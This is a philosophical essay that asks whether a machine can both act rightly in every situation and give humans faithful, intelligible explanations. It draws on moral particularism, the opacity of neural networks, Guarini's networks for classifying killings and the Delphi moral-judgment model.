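# Can a machine both act rightly and explain its moral decisions to humans?

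## The two demands and the argument that they conflict

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. *A moral companion* (2019), by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, traces the name to 1987, when M. Mitchell Waldrop used it for the ethical rules that might bind a computer's actions. People who would hand moral decisions to a machine tend to ask two things of it. They want it to do what is right in every kind of situation, including ones nobody foresaw and familiar ones that someone has reworded. They also want it to explain what it did in terms they can follow. Both demands look modest for a machine with a single job. They may conflict when the machine has to act well everywhere, because whatever makes its decisions consistently good may be too complicated for any explanation that is both short and true.

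Acting well everywhere presupposes a general ethic, a moral standard that settles what is right in any situation and not only within one profession or task. A machine shows reliable right action if it does what the general ethic requires in all those situations. An explanation is intelligible if its audience can follow it, check it and apply it to similar cases. It is faithful if it is true of what produced the decision. An explanation can easily have one of these qualities without the other. A smooth excuse can be intelligible but false, while a printout of every calculation inside a computer is faithful but useless to nearly everyone. A justifying explanation gives reasons why an act was right, whether or not those reasons led to the act, and a causal explanation describes what produced it.

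### Machines that act by ethics and machines that reason about it

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to make moral decisions or act on them. Misselhorn (2022) adds that the system must recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation and take them into account. Neither definition requires the machine to be conscious or responsible for what it does.

Most of the field starts from a classification by the philosopher James Moor. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with ethical impact agents, machines whose actions have moral consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, usually as safety or security features, such as a cockpit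 alarm that warns the pilot that the ground is near or a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents do all that and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's main example is normal adult humans.

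Moor thinks machine ethics should aim at explicit agents, which act from ethics and not merely in accordance with it. The demand for explanation is also hardest to meet for these agents. A cash machine's engineers can fully explain why it paid out fifty pounds, because they did the moral thinking when they designed it. An explicit agent does some of that thinking itself, so a causal explanation of its conduct has to describe what happened inside the machine.

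Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that "ethical" changes meaning over the course of Moor's list. It means "in line with ethics" when applied to the cash machine and "concerned with ethics" when applied to an explicit agent. They prefer to distinguish ethically aligned machines from machines with a capacity for ethical reasoning, and they treat the reasoning as a possible means to alignment. These definitions don't guarantee that the reasoning will lead to alignment, so a machine could reason at length about ethics and still act badly.

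The range of situations a machine must handle matters as much as whether it reasons. Cave and colleagues imagine a system that watches patients by camera, infers their blood sugar from the video and offers insulin once the estimate reaches a set threshold. Its decisions have serious consequences, but the hard part is the factual problem of estimating blood sugar. The moral part is a single simple rule. They contrast it with a healthcare robot that learns from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health should outweigh the duty to respect the patient's autonomy. That is a real moral problem, though still one within a single line of work. A general ethic must also cover situations its designers cannot imagine. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction, is short and applies that widely, but Moor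 shows how it goes wrong. Robots might have to roam the world preventing harm, or block any human plan that carries a risk.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott drew a further distinction, which later authors have restated loosely. He noticed that "machine ethics" can mean either imitating the decisions that count as ethical when people make them or modelling the reasoning by which people reach ethical conclusions. His terms are "ethical-decision makers" and "ethical reasoners". On his account, reasoning about ethics differs from other reasoning mainly in being extremely difficult, because the reasoner has to draw analogies between cases, judge whether vague precepts apply and settle conflicts among them. Making an ethical decision, however, requires a grasp of what an ethical conflict is, which he defines as a clash between self-interest and what ethics prescribes. Giving a reasoner the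 power to act would therefore not make it an ethical-decision maker.

Wilks quotes McDermott's distinction between deciding and reasoning, but renames the reasoning project the "ethical explanation problem". Reasoning and explaining are different, however. A program could model human moral reasoning without ever accounting to anyone for what it did, and another program could give reasons for a decision it had no part in. McDermott's distinction is therefore not the same as the one between acting rightly and explaining. Wilks also objects to the requirement of self-interest, on the grounds that no classical ethical theory requires the agent to have a stake in the outcome and Kant's would exclude it. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in their *Introduction* to a group of essays on the subject, count McDermott among the writers whose doubts would seem to thwart the whole project of building ethical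 machines. The dispute over self-interest matters less for the two demands than it might, since a machine could do the right thing and explain it truthfully without ever having felt a temptation.

### Opaque systems

In the older tradition of AI, programmers write down a system's knowledge and rules of inference as logical statements, which anyone with the right training can read. A neural network instead consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It shows the network examples and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. What the network has learned is spread across all the weights, so an engineer can read every one of them without finding out why the network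 gave a particular answer.

*The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* (2020), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, calls a network in this condition "epistemically opaque". Such a network is causally accessible, meaning that all its parts can be inspected, but nobody can trace its decisions step by step in terms a human can follow. According to the post, networks can also drift into new opaque configurations, so an explanation that was once accurate might not stay accurate.

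Language models show how far a system can learn from data before it becomes opaque. A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a text, and by repeating the estimate it can write. Early ones were simple enough to take apart on paper. Magerman, in *Statistical language learning*, a review of a textbook with the same title, works through one that combines three frequencies, which the training text supplies:

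chance of a word = 0.1 × (its frequency overall) + 0.3 × (its frequency after the previous word) + 0.6 × (its frequency after the previous two words)

With these weights the model greatly overestimates the chance that another "the" will follow "in the". Anyone can see from the formula that this happens because a tenth of the estimate comes from the overall frequency of "the", which is very common. Anyone can also see how to fix it, by letting the weights vary so that after a common pair of words the model relies almost entirely on what usually follows that pair. The language models that people now consult for advice are neural networks with billions of weights, and no one can diagnose their mistakes by reading the formula.

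Whether a system learns or follows written rules therefore does not by itself determine how transparent it is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) describes the view, common at the time, that AI's most powerful methods are often among its least transparent and that logic-based systems are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones. It also raises doubts about this view. A logical system with 200 rules may be more transparent than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but it is much less obvious which would be easier to understand with 100,000 rules or nodes. At that size, one can at least query the network for the probability of something. Apparent transparency may also depend partly on the tools people use to inspect a system, so better tools could make the same system less opaque.

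### The dispute over systems nobody can follow

Wilks reports that Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist who worked on language, wrote in 1996 that he did not want to deal with machine-learning systems if he could not understand how they reached their decisions, no matter how good the results. Wilks cites a surprising source for this, *Statistical Language Learning* (Charniak, 1994), which told AI researchers to switch paradigms and taught them statistical methods. But a person could welcome these methods and still refuse a system they could not understand, because the methods were related to the three-frequency model above and anyone could check the arithmetic. Magerman, who thought the book had too little mathematics, observed that such models had improved because researchers found out precisely why they misjudged certain events, not because anyone treated them as black boxes. The evidence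 for Charniak's refusal is Wilks's report, and the book is about language processing, so neither is a strong basis for claims about what he would have required of a moral machine.

In Wilks's paraphrase, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky make a similar demand, that machines must run on comprehensible rules if people are to tolerate them. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they ask for algorithms that are "transparent to inspection" and predictable to the people they govern. Their example is a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The algorithm never sees an applicant's race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and a test with ten equally qualified applicants confirms that it accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding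 out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a branching series of questions, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in poor areas.

The request still allows learning, since a decision tree can learn its questions from data. Catching errors is only one reason for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare predictability to the legal principle that judges should follow precedent. People can only write contracts if they know how courts will treat them, though an engineer may find it strange to bind the future to the past when technology keeps improving.

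They expect less predictability from machines that act across many domains. The designer of a toaster can picture bread in the slot and plan for it, but nobody can picture in advance the thousands of contexts a general AI would meet. They compare such an AI to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not say which move it would make, and if they had been able to write in a good move for every position, it would have played no better than they did. But the programmers could justifiably expect its moves to tend towards winning positions. Good behaviour in a general AI may likewise have "no simple specification over the behaviors themselves". Inspectors might verify that the machine was searching for solutions people would classify as ethical, without being able to predict which solution it would find. So although they want a bank's algorithm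 to be open to audit, they doubt that anyone could write down, act by act, what a generally good machine would do.

Wilks answered the call for transparency in 2019, on his own and in a joint article with the theologian Marius Dorobantu. Machines that take decisions already rely on machine learning, the reply goes, and it is unclear that the transparency their critics want will be available. Learned systems, at least in the current generation, will not follow the design that Charniak, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted, and might not perform as successfully if they did. Wilks noticed an awkward consequence for lawmakers: the European Commission had required learning systems to explain their decisions at a time when nobody knew how to make them do so systematically. (His own remedy is a separate program that explains alongside the one that acts.)

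The claim about performance needs evidence, but Wilks does not compare transparent systems with opaque ones. The closest support among these sources is a 2009 work by Nusser, which MIRI quotes at length. Nusser writes that methods that predict well are usually hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well. Nusser was writing about predicting data with the methods of that time. Prediction is a fair stand-in for moral performance only if acting rightly resembles fitting a complicated pattern, so people who think the two demands conflict have to argue that it does.

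### The incompatibility argument

Their argument can take the following form.

1. No short set of principles fixes what is right in every situation.
2. A machine that reliably acts rightly must therefore follow a pattern that has no short description.
3. Humans can follow only short explanations.
4. An explanation counts only if it is true to the whole pattern behind the machine's decisions.
5. So no machine can both act rightly with full reliability and explain its decisions to humans.

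A care robot might tell a doctor that a patient skipped a dose, and give as its reason that the patient's health was at risk. Another patient skips the same dose at the same risk, but the robot rightly keeps quiet because this patient has thought the matter over and refused the treatment. The robot's stated reason now needs an exception. A third patient has also refused, but while confused by the illness, so the exception needs an exception of its own. If such complications never run out, as premise 1 implies, a full account of when the robot speaks up keeps growing until the doctor can no longer understand it. Premise 4 rules out going back to "health was at risk", since the robot does not speak up whenever health is at risk.

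Premise 1 has support in moral philosophy from particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. The step from there to premise 2 is less secure than it looks, because even if there are no short principles, there may still be a short description. A description can pick out a pattern without listing every case. "Moves that tend to win" describes Deep Blue's play in five words, though there are too many moves to list. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that a general AI would need a similarly short specification, for instance an action "such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". A defender of the argument can reply that winning has an exact definition in chess but harm has none in ethics, so the specification only seems short, and anyone who tried to define "harmful" would have to deal with all the exceptions again. If that reply works, premise 2 stands,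 but a brief and correct definition of harm would refute both premises.

Moor grants something close to premise 1 but draws no pessimistic conclusion from it. Even if no algorithm can tell us exactly what to do in every situation, he writes, people manage to act ethically without one, and a robot could have an equivalent of whatever procedure they use. Robots, like people, can be competent without being perfect. His point shows how much premise 2 depends on the word "reliably". A machine that is allowed to err occasionally could follow a simpler pattern than one that must never err, and a simpler pattern would be easier to explain.

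Without premise 4, the argument would show only that the two demands are difficult to meet together, not that it is impossible. The premise requires a global explanation, which covers all of a system's behaviour. When people ask why somebody did something, they normally want a local explanation, which covers a single decision or a few similar ones. The doctor in the example might be content with "this patient was at risk and had not refused". It is also unclear at what level an explanation has to be true. Moor borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional stance, which is predicting and explaining a system as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, a word processor corrects a spelling because it "believes" the word is wrong and "wants" to fix it. Moor thinks such talk often roughly captures the flow of information at the right level, where an account of the circuits would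 be too cumbersome to use. The requirement in premise 4 is far easier to meet if roughly true accounts at that level count as faithful. The risk is that the same vocabulary will also fit a machine that works nothing like the explanation suggests.

Moor runs that risk in his proposal for testing machines. He argues that because humans disagree about ethics, asking a robot to justify its verdicts is a stronger test than comparing them with human ones. If its justifications were persuasive and as good as those of competent humans, he says, that would be evidence of its competence. But a justifying explanation can be persuasive even if the reasons it gives did not produce the robot's decision. In that case, the examiner can't tell from the robot's answers what it will do in the next case.

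In safety engineering, the two demands seem to support each other. Nusser observed that experts distrust opaque methods, even ones that are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can prove that they will do well on every possible input. A machine that reliably acts rightly must do so on every possible input. If the incompatibility argument is sound, a machine that met this demand perfectly would be too opaque for people to confirm its success by understanding it. They would have to rely on testing, or on the kind of check Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, which examines what the machine is trying to do.

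### Three strengths of the conclusion

"No machine can meet both demands" might mean that meeting both is impossible in principle, that present methods cannot do it, or only that it involves a trade-off, so that builders who insist on explanations must accept somewhat worse decisions, a narrower range of situations or a much higher cost. Only a conceptual or mathematical argument could establish impossibility, and one working machine would refute the claim. The second reading is a claim about engineering, which can go out of date. Testing the third requires building both a transparent system and an opaque one and comparing how well they do.

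As worded, the numbered argument would show that the two demands cannot be met together even in principle. None of the writers discussed here goes that far. Wilks comes nearest to claiming that present methods cannot meet both. He limits his doubt to the current generation of learned systems, and suggests that transparent versions might perform worse. Dorobantu agrees on both points. In 2013 MIRI summarised the view that transparent systems perform worse, with exceptions, and hoped that investment in transparent methods would narrow the gap.

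Bostrom and Yudkowsky see no conflict for a system with a single task, such as the bank's, because its designers can choose a kind of algorithm that people can inspect. For a general AI, they think verifying trustworthiness will take different methods and a different way of thinking, so the goal is beyond present methods but not impossible. They do give up permanently on predicting each of its acts, and anyone who counts such predictions as part of an explanation will find their position more pessimistic than it sounds.

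Charniak's reported refusal is a preference about which systems to work with. It presupposes that good results are possible without understanding, but leaves open whether the two must be separate. McDermott's doubt falls outside the scheme because he questions whether a machine can make an ethical decision at all, explained or not. Moor is the most hopeful of the group and expects explicit ethical agents to justify what they do. But he confines this hope to "at least in limited situations", where a few rules may well be enough, so it does not extend to a machine that has to satisfy a general ethic.

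## Whether right action can be stated in principles

Premise 1 of the incompatibility argument holds that no short set of principles determines what is right in every situation. Philosophers have long debated the related claim that ethics is codifiable, meaning that principles can capture what is right so fully that someone without moral judgment could apply them. If ethics were codifiable and the code were short, the incompatibility argument would fail, because a machine could follow the code and cite the relevant part as its explanation, and anyone could check its conduct against that part.

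People who deny codifiability hold different views. Some think there are no true moral principles. Others think there are true principles, but that they are too long for anyone to state. Still others accept that true principles can be stated, even briefly, but think that applying them takes judgment. For example, "Treat people fairly" may well be true, but it doesn't help someone who can't already tell what is fair.

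Premise 1 follows if there are no true principles, and also if the true ones are very long. It does not follow from the need for judgment, because a short principle can determine what is right without helping anyone find out what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) compares such principles to "buy low and sell high", which explains what success on the stock market consists in but is useless as a guide to choosing investments. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good, is another principle of this kind. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* lists what a machine would need to apply it: the probability of every outcome, enough understanding of society to foresee the consequences, and a scale for comparing one person's welfare with another's. So if utilitarianism is true, ethics might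 be uncodifiable in practice, but premise 1 is still false, because one sentence determines what is right in every case. Anyone who defends premise 1 therefore has to reject utilitarianism and every other theory that reduces ethics to a brief formula, a commitment that is easy to overlook. Many philosophers do reject utilitarianism, partly because it seems to permit pushing a man off a bridge to save five people from a runaway trolley.

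### McDowell's case against a moral code

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell gives the best-known argument that no rule book could replace moral judgment. He starts with kindness. A kind person notices other people's feelings and treats them as reasons to act. But sometimes a plan will upset one person when another has a right to see it carried out, and the right is what matters. Someone who always spared people's feelings would then act wrongly. If a virtue leads only to right conduct, a kind person must notice rights as well as feelings, and be able to tell which should decide the case. The same is true of anything else that might matter alongside feelings, so real kindness requires the whole of a person's moral sensitivity.

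McDowell finds it quite implausible that a virtuous person with any reasonably adult outlook deduces what to do from a general principle and the facts. Someone might write down the rule that people should give up a pleasure to comfort a friend in trouble. The rule works when the pleasure is a party and the friend wants company. It gives the wrong answer if the friend would rather be alone, or if the party is for a second friend who has been dreading that nobody will come. The rule's author can add a clause for each of these cases, but McDowell claims that, however subtle the code becomes, cases will keep turning up in which applying it mechanically strikes its own author as wrong, even though the author has not changed their mind.

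This invites the objection that people who follow no formula can't be consistent, since consistency means treating like cases alike and only a formula seems able to determine which cases are alike. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and sincerely regards this as going on in the same way. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both ways of continuing, and so does the pupil's earlier assurance, "I'm adding 2 each time". When people expect each other to write 1002, they rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing. This sense comes from a common human nature and upbringing, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. McDowell reasons that if even arithmetic depends on this, ethics can depend on it too and still be rational.

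The discussion of Wittgenstein removes an objection to uncodifiability but can't establish it, because the discussion applies just as well to adding 2, for which there is a perfectly good formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that if moral principles had only the same limitations as the basic rules of logic, followers of Kant, who derive morality from a supreme principle, "could sleep easily". McDowell distinguishes ethics from arithmetic by observing that moral codes keep failing. He spends about a paragraph on this, citing Aristotle's view that the best generalisations hold only for the most part and otherwise trusting readers to recognise the experience. Repeated failure is decent evidence against every code written so far, but it is weaker evidence that no code could succeed, and it doesn't show whether the list of exceptions is infinite or just longer than people have patience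 for.

McDowell's view of explanation creates a difficulty for the incompatibility argument. Suppose someone misses a party to talk to a friend, and explains that the friend was in trouble and open to being comforted. According to McDowell, this makes the motive completely intelligible. To understand the act as virtuous, the listener must also see why the friend's trouble stood out over other facts that could have moved a good person to do something else. No general ranking of concerns can supply this, but the agent may be able to get the listener to see it by describing the case well or comparing it with others. So McDowell, who did more than any other philosopher to make premise 1 respectable, thinks that good people can explain what they do briefly and truthfully. He would see no need for premise 4, which requires an explanation to be true to the whole pattern behind the agent's decisions.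 But his explanations work between people who already see most situations in the same way, and a machine may not share that way of seeing them.

### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, goes further than McDowell and holds that moral reasoning needs no rules. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, warns against confusing the two positions, since a person can deny that any rule book is complete and still think that moral reasoning needs some rules. Dancy's main argument is what he calls the holism of reasons, the doctrine that a consideration which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another.

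Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*, introduces the idea with an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you believe that a drug you took has swapped red and blue in your vision, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. It is no longer a reason to believe that the thing is red, not even one outweighed by a stronger reason. Dancy thinks reasons for action behave in the same way. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it when the point is to protest against a law that interferes in private life. It may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that is no reason to do it. And if you have promised not to keep your next three promises, it is far from clear that your next promise gives you a reason to do anything.

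Dancy's examples are persuasive, but they don't establish premise 1. The drug case needs only one extra clause: a red appearance is a reason to believe "red", unless you have taken the drug, in which case it is a reason to believe "blue". Critics of particularism have argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's longer survey, that reasons might change direction according to rules that people could write down. Kant arguably held a view of this kind about happiness, which on his theory counts in favour of an act if its pursuit is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy replied that principles would then be "cosmic accidents". That may be a good reason for philosophers to stop looking for them, but it doesn't help to show that a machine's conduct would be hard to explain. If the list of rules were short, people could use it to explain the conduct, whether or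 not the list was an accident. Premise 1 therefore depends on how many such rules there are, which Dancy's examples can't show.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that only a finite number of considerations can matter morally, and that only a finite number of conditions can alter their effect. They reason that a wise person can judge new cases reliably, which would be impossible if either number were unlimited. Others suggest that even a wise person's judgment may fail in utterly unfamiliar circumstances. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, a finite list could still be much too long to explain to anyone.

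### Basic duties and built-in exceptions

Sukristiono (2025) observes in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, a defence of particularism, that McDowell attacks only principles without exceptions, not more flexible ones. The standard example of a flexible theory is W. D. Ross's, from 1930, which lists basic duties that include keeping promises, being just, doing good and not causing harm. Each duty always counts for or against an act, but none always outweighs the others. Justice always counts in an act's favour, yet an unjust act might still be the right one if it were the only way to save Holland from flooding.

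Ross's short list of duties does not refute premise 1, because the list alone doesn't determine what is right. When duties conflict, somebody has to decide which matters more in the circumstances, and Ross did not think exceptionless principles could do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that he was a generalist about the basic duties and a particularist about what a person should do overall. Engineers have nonetheless built systems around duties like his. A machine with the list could say which duty prevailed, but explaining why it prevailed this time, and whether it would prevail next time, would require the part that Ross left to judgment.

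Other generalists try to write the judgment into the principle. Dancy's example starts with the claim that my having promised to do something is a reason to do it. But the promised act might be immoral, so the reason must be that I promised and that the act is not immoral. Someone might also have forced me to promise, so the reason must be that I promised, that the act is not immoral and that I was not under duress. Dancy sees no obvious place for this to stop, although he allows that people may eventually be unable to think of another counterexample, leaving a very complex principle with none known.

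Dancy objects that the result is no longer a reason. The fact that I promised counts in favour of keeping my word, while the fact that nobody threatened me only enables the promise to count. The generalist is left with a guarantee that the result contains a reason. I think this distinction is sound, but for machines it does less damage to generalism than Dancy supposes, because an engineer would want such a guarantee. The machine could also explain itself briefly, as people do, by citing the promise and omitting the enabling conditions. The listener would have trouble only when applying the explanation to another case, where it would matter which conditions had been omitted.

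The exceptions would also be longer if they were spelled out. The phrase "not immoral" is short because it relies on someone who can already recognise immorality. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini (2010) considers what it would take to replace such phrases with descriptions that use no moral terms. For example, Habib may promise to take Jasmine to the parade because he is her father. A stranger who made her the same promise without consulting her parents would be acting wrongly, even if the outing made everyone happier. Whether a promise is acceptable depends on family ties, professional roles and other relationships, and on what people have already promised. Guarini is not sure that any manageable statement could cover all of this without using moral terms.

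### A pattern without a short statement

Particularists hold that right acts have nothing describable in common. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) argues that if this were so, nobody could learn the word "right" from examples. It first observes that moral judgments follow the descriptive facts. Someone who hears that an act broke a promise may judge it wrong, then judge it right on learning that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then judge it wrong again on learning that many more lives were lost as a result. If the descriptions that make acts right had nothing in common, a child who had heard people call a few hundred acts right would have no basis for calling the next one right. Since people do learn the word, the paper concludes that these descriptions have something in common, and that whatever they share gives us a principle.

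The dilemma is compatible with Dancy's switching reasons, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept. It threatens the further claim that no finite principle captures the switches. Dancy's *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) denies that learning from instances requires the kind of similarity that only a generalist can believe in. Judging by his encyclopedia entry, he seems to have in mind the way competent speakers of English can use "and" in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without a core meaning that fits every use. They have learned a range of contributions that the word can make, and this lets them cope with new ones. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication* also defends the view that right acts have no natural feature in common, but argues only that the objection is less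 compelling than it looks.

McDowell had already used the point about learning to argue the opposite. Teachers show a pupil a few examples, with some explanation of why each is the thing to do, and the pupil goes on to new cases. If a hidden formula guided the pupil, the pupil would have had to guess it from that limited instruction, though no one, including the teacher, can state it. This seems more mysterious than the original puzzle of how the pupil goes on to new cases.

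Both sides can be partly right. Jackson, Pettit and Smith show that there must be some pattern for a learner to pick up. That pattern counts as a principle if a principle can be of any length, but it may not if a principle has to be something a person could state, remember and reason with. For example, people recognise a friend's face in bad light and at odd angles, so there is certainly a pattern, but nobody can write instructions that would let a stranger do it. In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland thinks moral knowledge may be like this. He doubts that a living creature could find the relevant rule among the enormous number it would need, and apply it, in the time that situations allow. He looks to neural networks for a better model of how people store what they know.

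Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. A standard that filled a thousand encyclopaedia volumes would not be surveyable, and Guarini suspects that even one volume would be too much. A computer can handle a standard that long. Guarini estimates that a thousand volumes hold about as much text as the 200 million lines of code in one version of the Debian operating system, which ordinary machines ran without trouble.

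The incompatibility argument requires a pattern of right action that can be learned but is too long for a person to take in. A machine could learn it from examples, or run it as a very long program, and do the right thing every time. If someone asked for the standard behind its decisions, it could offer only the full version, which nobody could read, or a summary that would be false in some cases. Premise 1 can therefore be true even if particularism is false and a principle covers every case, provided that the principle is long enough.

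Whether the moral pattern really is that long is another matter. McDowell's observation about how little teaching people need points the other way. A learner who gets the idea from a few cases must already have had most of what it takes, so the part that remains to be taught may be quite small. But this makes the pattern short only for learners and listeners who share the starting point. Someone who had to explain it to a being without human needs and feelings would have to begin much further back. (How many bits a full statement would take is a question for mathematics.)

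### Networks that classify killings

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how a learner could tell right from wrong without using principles. Following this suggestion, Guarini built networks to classify short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing another to die. Each description gave the agent, the act and the person affected, usually followed by one or more motives or consequences. For "Jill kills Jack to make money" and "Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge", the correct output was −1, meaning unacceptable. Guarini used simple recurrent networks, which read a description piece by piece and retain information about the earlier pieces, so the effect of a motive can depend on the act that preceded it. Every training case contained a motive or a consequence, but some test cases contained neither.

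According to Graff's account of the 2006 experiment, the training labels came from the moral intuitions of 60 college students, and the network extended them to new cases "with some accuracy". So far this favours Dancy, since nobody had given the network a rule. But Guarini drew nearly the opposite conclusion after asking what makes some cases more alike than others. People who argue by analogy treat similarity as a matter of degree, and Guarini doubts that Dancy can explain this without general standards. A standard such as "killing a human counts against an act" could explain why many cases resemble each other, including killings that are acceptable overall and killings whose victims were far from blameless. Guarini later examined the internal states of such a network and found that standards of this kind, much like Ross's duties, helped to describe how it had arranged the cases.

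This should caution anyone who infers from the absence of written rules that a network has learned nothing like a rule. I would not conclude more than that from it. Guarini had sorted each case into an act, motives and consequences before the network saw it, and so had already decided which features might matter, which McDowell thought no code could do. It is not surprising that a network trained on such neatly sorted cases developed neat standards. Guarini acknowledges the problem of scale when discussing a different system, a learning program by Anderson and Anderson that had produced a surveyable principle, but only for a very limited part of medical ethics.

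### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that gave moral verdicts on whatever its users typed in. Liwei Jiang and colleagues started from an existing model with 11 billion weights. They trained it first on tests of common sense and then on 1.7 million human judgments about everyday situations, which they had compiled from five earlier collections. For each situation Delphi returned a short written judgment and a label of good, bad or discretionary.

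Delphi's developers deliberately gave it no general principles. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) see the appeal of this in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, since a programmer who started from "thou shall not kill" would have to add exceptions for self-defence, for killing a spider in the house and for figurative uses such as "killing time". Users began posting examples of Delphi's mistakes almost as soon as the website opened. The developers responded by relabelling the site as a research demonstration and changing the software to stop racist and sexist verdicts.

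To find out what Delphi had learned in place of rules, Fraser and colleagues gave it questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks. Delphi gave most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, and least to loyalty to one's group. It agreed with every statement that all people's welfare matters equally, and with none that justified harming someone for the greater good. This is roughly the outlook the researchers had expected from the young, English-speaking North Americans who they assumed had supplied most of the judgments. In early trials, however, Delphi agreed with all the statements in one questionnaire and rejected nearly all their direct negations, so the researchers had to write milder forms of disagreement to find any differences in its answers. It also seemed to treat "sometimes" as compatible with "always", where a person would normally take it to mean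 "not always".

Fraser and colleagues reason that if Delphi could judge situations it had never seen, it "must have learned some general principles". Jackson, Pettit and Smith make the same argument about the child, and both arguments have the same gap. Success on new cases shows that Delphi had picked up a pattern, but not that the pattern can be stated briefly. The questionnaires described Delphi's leanings but didn't produce a brief statement of the pattern, and nobody could have used the scores to predict Delphi's answer about a particular broken promise.

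By the time the journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Jiang and colleagues were describing Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States. They reported that it generalised better than off-the-shelf language models but had limited awareness of other cultures and was prone to pervasive biases, and they argued for combining learned judgments with explicit principles. General-purpose language models have since made a specialised system for moral verdicts look dated. Delphi worked with moral questions in ordinary language, without the tidy categories of Guarini's networks. Its results showed that much of everyday morality can be learned this way, although it made too many mistakes to be considered reliable.

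### Machines outside the human form of life

Graff thinks that neither rules nor learning will produce a machine with full moral competence. To argue against rules, he applies McDowell's ideas to a robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. If the man refuses, the robot must decide whether to tell his family. The right choice depends on whether he can make a rational decision, how overbearing the family is and much else. A rule such as "tell the family if they are appropriately concerned about his health" would require further rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through how often they visit, what they say and their tone. Graff also draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's point that a good friend responds to a history unique to that friendship, whereas a rule can include only features that might recur.

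People often miss morally relevant features too, but Graff replies that we can draw a person's attention to what they missed and expect them to do better in general, while a rule-based machine just gets one more rule. This seems right for systems whose designers write every rule by hand. Graff still sees a use for such systems where officials ought to be impersonal and few features are relevant, as when hospitals sort casualties after a disaster.

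Learning machines escape the rigidity, but Graff doubts they will draw the right lesson from their examples. Suppose a robot has learned to stop a forgetful patient from buying food that contains gluten. If it has actually learned to react to anything shaped like bread, it will keep interfering when gluten-free bread reaches the shops, and needlessly restrict the patient's freedom. A human carer would know that the point was to prevent harm. Image classifiers have made stranger mistakes, such as labelling a panda a gibbon after a change to the picture that no person would notice. Graff traces such errors to Wittgenstein's problem that any set of examples is compatible with many ways of continuing. People settle on the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing, which machines lack. Graff grants that a learning machine might do as well as good people, or better, but claims that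 we could not reliably know this in advance.

Part of this argument was true of Guarini's networks but is not true of current language models. Graff writes that training gives a network nothing but labels or numbers, and that when it goes wrong we can't ask it to imagine someone else's point of view. Current language models learn from an enormous quantity of text in which people scold, excuse, console and correct one another. A user can tell such a model what was wrong with its answer and why, and get a revised answer that takes the reason into account. The bread example is also much weaker now, since a model that can read "gluten-free" on a label doesn't have to go by the shape of the loaf. Graff mentions language models only briefly, as evidence that networks can learn some skills that nobody has codified, and argues that morality is harder because its inputs are richer and society keeps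 changing. The richness of the inputs is now less of a difficulty for any situation that someone can describe in words, though a model that hasn't lived through a friendship still depends on what people tell it about that friendship.

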